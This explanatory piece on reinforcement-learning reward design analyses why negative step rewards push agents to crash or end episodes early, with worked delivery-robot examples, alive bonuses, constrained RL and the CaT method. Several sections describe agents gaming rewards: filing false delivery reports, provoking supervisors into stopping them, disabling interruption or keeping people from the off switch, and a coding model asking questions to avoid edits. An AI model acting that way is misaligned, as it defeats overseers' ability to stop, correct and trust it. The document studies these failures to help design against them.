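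Inspections make a difference. Suppose the designer checks a fraction d of reported deliveries, withholds the reward from each false one and charges F points for it. A false report then returns (1 − d)G − dF on average. An honest delivery is better when

F > 100/d − G.

With no goal reward, the penalty must exceed 100 if the designer checks every report, 500 for one in five, and 10,000 for one in a hundred. A goal reward of 50 lowers each figure by 50, because a robot that fails an inspection also loses the reward. If the designer can't tell a false report from a true one by inspection, no penalty will deter false reports.

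### Getting a person to stop the run

People who supervise an agent usually want to be able to stop it, and an agent that expects only negative rewards if it continues has a reason to make them stop it.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tested the opposite problem, an agent that prevents people from interrupting it. The agent moves through a small warehouse, losing 1 point per step and earning 50 for reaching a goal. On the way, it must cross a square that interrupts it half the time, but it can first take a detour to press a button that disables the interruption. An interrupted agent stays where it is and keeps losing 1 point per step until the episode ends. If interruption instead ended the episode at once with no further loss, the agent would still prefer to reach the goal from anywhere less than 50 steps away, but without the goal reward it should prefer to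 be interrupted.

Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, analyse an agent whose supervisor loses patience. In their Termination MDP, each action has a hidden annoyance score. If the scores so far add up to A, the supervisor stops the agent on the current step with probability

ρ = 1/(1 + e^(b − A)),

where b measures the supervisor's tolerance. With b = 8, a robot that never annoys anyone has a 0.03% chance of being stopped on each step, or about 3% over a 100-step delivery. Once A reaches 8, the chance is 50% on every step.

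Once stopped, the agent receives zero reward until the episode's time runs out. Every other reward in the model is between 0 and 1, so being stopped can never increase the agent's total reward. Tennenholtz and colleagues therefore argue that avoiding termination and maximising reward are aligned goals.

That conclusion depends on the sign of the rewards. If the current step gives r and the rest of the run would be worth V, the agent can expect

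r + (1 − ρ)V.

Suppose one annoying action would raise ρ from almost zero to 0.5. This lowers the expected return by about 49.5 points if V is +99 and raises it by the same amount if V is −99. A delivery robot that loses 1 point per step could take an action with an annoyance score of 8 and expect a stop after two steps on average, losing 2 points instead of 100. Learning more accurately what people dislike would make it easier for the robot to provoke them.

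Tennenholtz and colleagues tested only the case where rewards are positive. They used a driving game that rewarded overtaking, and built a simulated passenger from 512 examples of five people stopping the car. A standard algorithm averaged a reward of 4.9 without a penalty for stops and 7.4 with a fixed penalty for each stop. Their own algorithm, which estimates the annoyance scores, averaged 8.3 without the penalty and 7.7 with it. Results varied a lot between runs, but the averages are roughly what one would expect if an agent that can predict stops already avoids them to keep its future rewards.

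An agent can also hand the task back to a person before it risks a penalty. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made to users' code, and it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Asking is useful when a request is ambiguous, but under this reward the model still had an incentive to ask however rarely it edited. Jackson and colleagues saw through monitoring that edits were falling and changed the reward, since otherwise the model would have edited less and less.

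Goldstein and Robinson note that if a shutdown-seeking system tries to overpower people first, people could let it shut down. That might end the immediate danger. But if people did this throughout training, an agent penalized at every step would learn that misbehaving gets it stopped sooner.

Penalizing the agent for being stopped creates the opposite problem. Suppose the delivery robot loses 70 points whenever a person stops it. With 90 steps to go, it would still gain 20 points by getting itself stopped. With 40 steps to go, it would lose 30 points if stopped, so it would have a reason to keep people away from the switch.

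## What works besides a larger penalty?

A designer can often remove the gain from ending an episode without raising the crash penalty. The most common method is an alive bonus.

### Alive bonuses

Suppose the agent gets b extra points for each step it takes, and the episode ends after n steps. The bonuses add up to

b + γb + … + γⁿ⁻¹b = b/(1 − γ) − γⁿ × b/(1 − γ).

The first term, b/(1 − γ), is the same for every episode, including one that never ends, so it can't affect which policy is best. The remaining term is a penalty of b/(1 − γ) for ending the episode, discounted over n steps. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 point per step therefore has the same effect as a penalty of 100 points for ending the episode.

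The charge applies to every ending, including a successful one. This table shows the delivery robot's discounted returns if a crash loses 50 points:

| Bonus per step | Crash at once | Deliver in 100 steps | Drive forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −50 | −63.4 | −100 |
| 0.5 | −50 | −31.7 | −50 |
| 1 | −50 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −50 | 63.4 | 100 |

Delivering is the best choice only for bonuses between about 0.21 and 1. With no bonus the robot does best by crashing, and with a bonus of 2 it does best by driving forever. If crashing carried no penalty, no bonus would make delivering the best choice, because crashing would beat it below 1 and driving forever would beat both above 1.

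An agent that finishes loses the later per-step bonuses, which the designer can offset by adding b/(1 − γ) points for arrival. With a bonus of 1 and an extra 100 points just after the last step, delivering is worth 36.6, driving forever 0, and crashing −50. Raising the crash penalty from 50 to 150 would produce the same differences between these values, so the bonus has no real advantage in a task with a goal.

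Per-step bonuses are better suited to tasks where falling over is the only way to end early. *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard bonus totals for a full episode as 1,000 points for a simulated hopper or walker and 5,000 for a humanoid. Over 1,000 steps, that is 1 or 5 points per step, which at γ = 0.99 is equivalent to a penalty of 100 or 500 for falling.

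### Charging for the steps not taken

Without discounting, the equivalent penalty depends on the time left. If an episode can last at most T steps and ends after n, the bonuses total bn, which is bT minus b for each of the T − n steps not taken. A designer can subtract b for each of those steps directly, and only after a failure.

Suppose the delivery robot has a limit of 200 steps, which really does end the task, and a crash loses 1 point for every step left. Crashing after n steps then returns

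−n − (200 − n) = −200,

whatever n is. No run can score lower, so even a delivery that takes 199 steps is better than a crash. The charge shrinks as the episode goes on, whereas a fixed penalty of 200 would stay at 200 with only 10 steps left. With γ = 0.99, the charge should be the discounted sum of the remaining step penalties, which is 86.6 with 200 steps left, 63.4 with 100 and 18.2 with 20.

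The robot also needs to observe the time left, because without a clock it may estimate the returns above wrongly. Suppose it usually reaches a certain square with 20 steps left, and usually reaches the next square much earlier in the episode, with enough time to walk the 80 steps from there to the delivery point. It learns to expect a loss of about 20 points if it crashes in the first square and about 81 if it moves on. On a rare early visit to the first square, with 150 steps left, it therefore crashes and loses 150 points, when it could have delivered and lost only 81.

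A shrinking penalty also penalizes late crashes only lightly. With 5 steps left, a robot loses only 5 points by crashing, which may not deter it if it can gain something from a last-moment dive. The designer should add a fixed penalty for the damage itself.

Thomas and colleagues let a penalty of C points per step continue after failure, which has a similar effect. Their program doesn't have to simulate the extra steps, because it uses −C/(1 − γ) as the value of any failed state. For the delivery robot at γ = 0.99, C = 1 makes an immediate crash worth −100, well below the −63.4 for a delivery. This value doesn't depend on the time, so the robot doesn't need a clock. The method also suits tasks where the time limit only truncates the episode. In imitation learning, an algorithm can instead learn the reward that follows the end of an episode from demonstrations.

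### Letting failed episodes run on

The designer can instead leave the crashed robot in the simulation, losing points until the time limit. The crash then saves it nothing.

The standard half-cheetah task has a fixed length of this kind. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) changed it so that a fall ends the episode with a penalty of 1 point. The paper reasonably calls this penalty immaterial beside returns in the thousands, but an agent early in training that averages −0.1 points per step would lose about 10 discounted points by staying up for the full 1,000 steps, so it would do better to fall.

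Fixed-length episodes waste training time, since an inexperienced agent that falls after 20 of its 1,000 steps spends the other 980 in a failed state. Sun and colleagues trained two algorithms on the hopper, walker and humanoid with the alive bonus removed. Both learned to move only when a fall ended the episode. Even without the bonus, a fall that ended the episode forfeited any further reward for moving forward.

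Hämäläinen and colleagues found a likely reason for the faster learning when they plotted the returns of a simulated humanoid around its trained policy. Ending the episode when any part of its body except the feet touched the ground removed false optima where a learner could get stuck.

If the agent would otherwise waste 980 steps, it makes more sense to end the episode and apply the penalty for those steps all at once. The incentive is the same, and the computer can start a new attempt.

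### Setting a separate limit on failures

Constrained reinforcement learning treats safety as a limit separate from the reward. The designer sets the limit, such as 0.05 falls per episode, and the algorithm looks for the policy with the highest return that stays within it.

A common method subtracts λ points from the return for each fall. The algorithm raises λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, while falls exceed the limit and lowers it when they are below the limit, so λ is in effect an adjustable catastrophe penalty. The Minmax penalty also adjusts itself, while planners that put the chance of success first need no finite penalty.

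The adjustment can be slow. Daneshmand and colleagues used a limit of 0.05 and a learning rate of 0.035 for λ. With those settings, if the delivery robot crashed in every episode, each simple update would raise λ by 0.035 × 0.95, or about 0.033. λ would take about 3,000 updates to rise from near zero past the undiscounted threshold of 100, and crashing would remain the best choice until then.

Moving the step penalties into a constraint can also make the agent seek termination again. Suppose the delivery robot may use at most 80 units of energy per episode, and each step uses 1. A 100-step delivery breaks the limit, but crashing within 80 steps satisfies it. A limit on average energy per step would avoid this, because ending early doesn't lower the average.

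*ECO* (2026), which trains a humanoid to walk within an energy limit, found that episodes were much shorter with five constraints than with two, both for its own method and for the two other constrained methods it tested. The robots may have been ending episodes to reduce their accumulated costs, or the extra constraints may simply have made walking harder to learn.

Daneshmand and colleagues compared two constrained methods, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, with SafeExplorer, which switches to a separate recovery controller whenever the robot leaves a safe region. On the four-legged ant, SafeExplorer reached the target return in all 10 training runs. Neither constrained method reached it in any run, though CPO fell about as rarely as SafeExplorer.

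The comparison favours SafeExplorer because it starts with a recovery controller that fell 17,723 times during its own training. If those falls count towards a single run, SafeExplorer had about half as many falls as standard PPO training, instead of 43 times fewer.

### Keeping every reward above zero

If rewards are never negative, the agent has no losses to avoid by ending the episode. By default, legged_gym ensures this by replacing a step's total reward with zero when it is negative.

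For the delivery robot, clipping changes every per-step reward of −1 to 0. If it also clips the crash penalty, crashing and delivering both return 0, so the designer should add the penalty after clipping. A goal reward would also help. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 50 for arriving makes a 100-step delivery worth 18.5 and a 150-step delivery worth 11.2. Faster deliveries still return more, but only because of discounting.

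Some researchers still set a floor of zero on the reward, as Daneshmand and colleagues did for a simulated Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. The robot earns up to 4 points per step for matching a commanded speed and up to 2 for matching a turning rate. It also gets an alive bonus of 1 and loses points for faults such as jerky movement and poor posture, but there is no separate penalty for falling.

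Even if the robot stands still when given its fastest movement command, it gets about 2.3 points per step before deductions. The floor therefore removes the difference in reward between bad and worse steps mainly when the robot moves violently or has very poor posture.

Removing the incentive to fall doesn't prevent accidents. With this reward, robots trained with standard PPO fell roughly 17,500 times per run, compared with 830 for SafeExplorer. Training the recovery controller for this robot had itself involved 5,469 falls.

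Turning each penalty into a separate positive reward preserves more information than clipping the total. For example, e^(−x²) always gives a smaller error a higher reward, such as 0.78 for an error of 0.5 and 0.37 for an error of 1. Hämäläinen and colleagues suggest combining such rewards with ending episodes early as a default, because the designer then doesn't have to tune a bonus or a termination penalty. However, they measured slower search with exponential rewards.

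### Ending the rewards when a limit is broken

Once ending an episode leaves the agent with less reward than continuing, designers can use endings to enforce other limits. Sun and colleagues end an episode as soon as the agent exceeds its safety budget, and give it a final reward at that point. They prove that if this final reward is low enough, the best policy is the same as under the original constraint. When step rewards are negative, this is the same requirement as making the catastrophe penalty large enough.

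One of their tests was a maze with lava. The agent lost 0.1 points per step and earned 30 for each step at the goal, with a limit of 32 steps. An agent that never found the goal would lose at most 3.2 points, so a lava penalty above 3.2 makes wandering better than stepping into the lava. Their method succeeded in 10 of 10 trials on an easy maze and 8 of 10 on a hard one. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian succeeded in 0 to 4 of 10.

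Early endings alone don't explain the method's results, because Sun and colleagues also gave the agent a memory of recent steps. They added it because an agent whose episodes keep ending early sees only a small part of its surroundings and learns little about the rest. If a task allows some violations, the agent also needs to observe how much of its violation budget and time is left.

#### Partial endings

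Ending every episode the first time a robot breaks a constraint can stop it from learning at all. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024) found this in their paper on the *CaT* ("constraints as terminations") method, using a four-legged robot with more than 60 limits on quantities such as joint torque and foot impact. An untrained robot always breaks some of these limits, so this one probably never received a useful reward.

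CaT instead gives each violation a probability δ of ending the rewards, and δ grows with the size of the violation. The simulation continues, but the algorithm multiplies the current reward and all later ones by 1 − δ. For most limits, the maximum δ rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training, but for collisions and excessive foot forces the maximum is 1 throughout.

In simulation on flat ground, the methods compared as follows:

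| Method | Average return | Time above the torque limit |
|---|---|---|
| CaT | 682.9 | 0.5% |
| N-P3O, a penalty-based constrained method | 593.2 | 8% |
| End the rewards at any violation | 0 | – |

The researchers used their own version of N-P3O, so its original developers might have got more out of it.

CaT depends on rewards never being negative. Suppose the delivery robot expects to lose 100 points from now on. A violation with δ = 0.25 changes its expected return from −100 to −75, so the robot does better by breaking the limit deliberately. Chane-Sane and colleagues assume non-negative rewards and say this loses no generality if rewards have a lower bound. That is true only if the designer first adds a constant large enough to make every reward non-negative, and the constant then acts as an alive bonus.

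It can also make a robot too cautious. On a real obstacle course, a robot rewarded for following commands often would not climb stairs sideways and succeeded in 42.5% of attempts. The researchers then made following commands one of the limits, so standing still became a violation too. Success on those stairs rose to 85%, but the share of time the robot spent above the torque limit rose from 0.3% to 1.8%.

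Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, found that even one negative reward term can cause trouble, because breaking a limit multiplies the term by 1 − δ and so shrinks the penalty. If a robot loses 0.4 points for using too much power and also breaks a limit with δ = 0.25, it loses only 0.3. At δ = 1 the penalty disappears. They therefore write each such term as a reward between fixed, nonnegative bounds, so that a violation lowers it as intended. The same violation would reduce a reward of 0.6 to 0.45.

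They tested this on a simulated four-legged robot with an arm, under lunar gravity. It spent as little as a tenth of the time breaking the softer limits that a robot trained without constraints did, and it never broke a hard one. They note that the softer limits aren't guarantees, since a small violation may be worthwhile if it earns enough reward. CaT also uses only the largest δ at each step, so a robot already breaking one limit badly loses nothing extra by breaking another slightly.

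*Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) objects that CaT gives a learning signal only after a violation. It proposes a penalty that starts to rise shortly before the limit.

#### What the constant does

*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz et al., 2026) derives the effect of adding a constant b to every reward in methods of this kind. The return, multiplied by 1 − γ, rises by b times the probability that the rewards survive to a random time, which is reached by continuing for each further step with probability γ. An alive bonus is therefore a Lagrange multiplier for a limit on that probability. If effort f lies between 0 and 1, a reward of 1 − f already contains a bonus of 1, whereas a reward of −f would make violations attractive.

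A simulated human with 90 muscles learned to walk using the reward 1 − f. Its gait matched the most realistic one from an earlier method, and it reached its own best gait after 21 million steps instead of 90 million. This is good evidence that the method can learn efficiently, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the constant 1.

The approach doesn't suit every limit. Milosevic and colleagues show that the survival probability can stay the same while the total constraint violation grows without bound. For a budget such as fuel, they recommend constraining the total.

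### Checking a reward function

A designer can find many of these problems before training by comparing a few returns:

1. List every way a run can stop, including success, each kind of failure, the time limit, a human stop, a software crash and any run that training discards. Add the option of never finishing.
2. Check in the code what the agent receives on the last step and what the learning algorithm assumes will follow. In the three tasks of Daneshmand and colleagues, the last reward in a fall includes a penalty of 1 for the half-cheetah, is 0 for the Go1, and still includes the alive bonus for the ant.
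3. Calculate the highest return available through each ending, using the discount factor from training.
4. Calculate the return of the worst run that would still be acceptable.
5. Change the rewards if any unacceptable ending scores higher than that run.

Suppose the delivery robot has a crash penalty of 70, an open door 10 steps away and a time limit of 200 steps that ends the task. The designer would accept a delivery that takes up to 150 steps. At γ = 0.99, the returns are:

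| Run | Return |
|---|---|
| Leave through the door | −9.6 |
| Deliver in 100 steps | −63.4 |
| Crash at once | −70 |
| Deliver in 150 steps | −77.9 |
| Drive around until the time limit | −86.6 |

Crashing still earns a higher return than the slowest acceptable delivery, although the crash penalty looks large enough when compared with the 100-step delivery. The crash penalty should be above 77.9, and the penalty for leaving through the door should be about 76.

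The designer should repeat the check from other states, especially the one furthest from the goal, and with the runs an untrained agent produces. If an untrained robot usually drives around until the time limit, it would still do better to crash if the penalty were 80. The penalty would have to be above 86.6 for driving on to be better.
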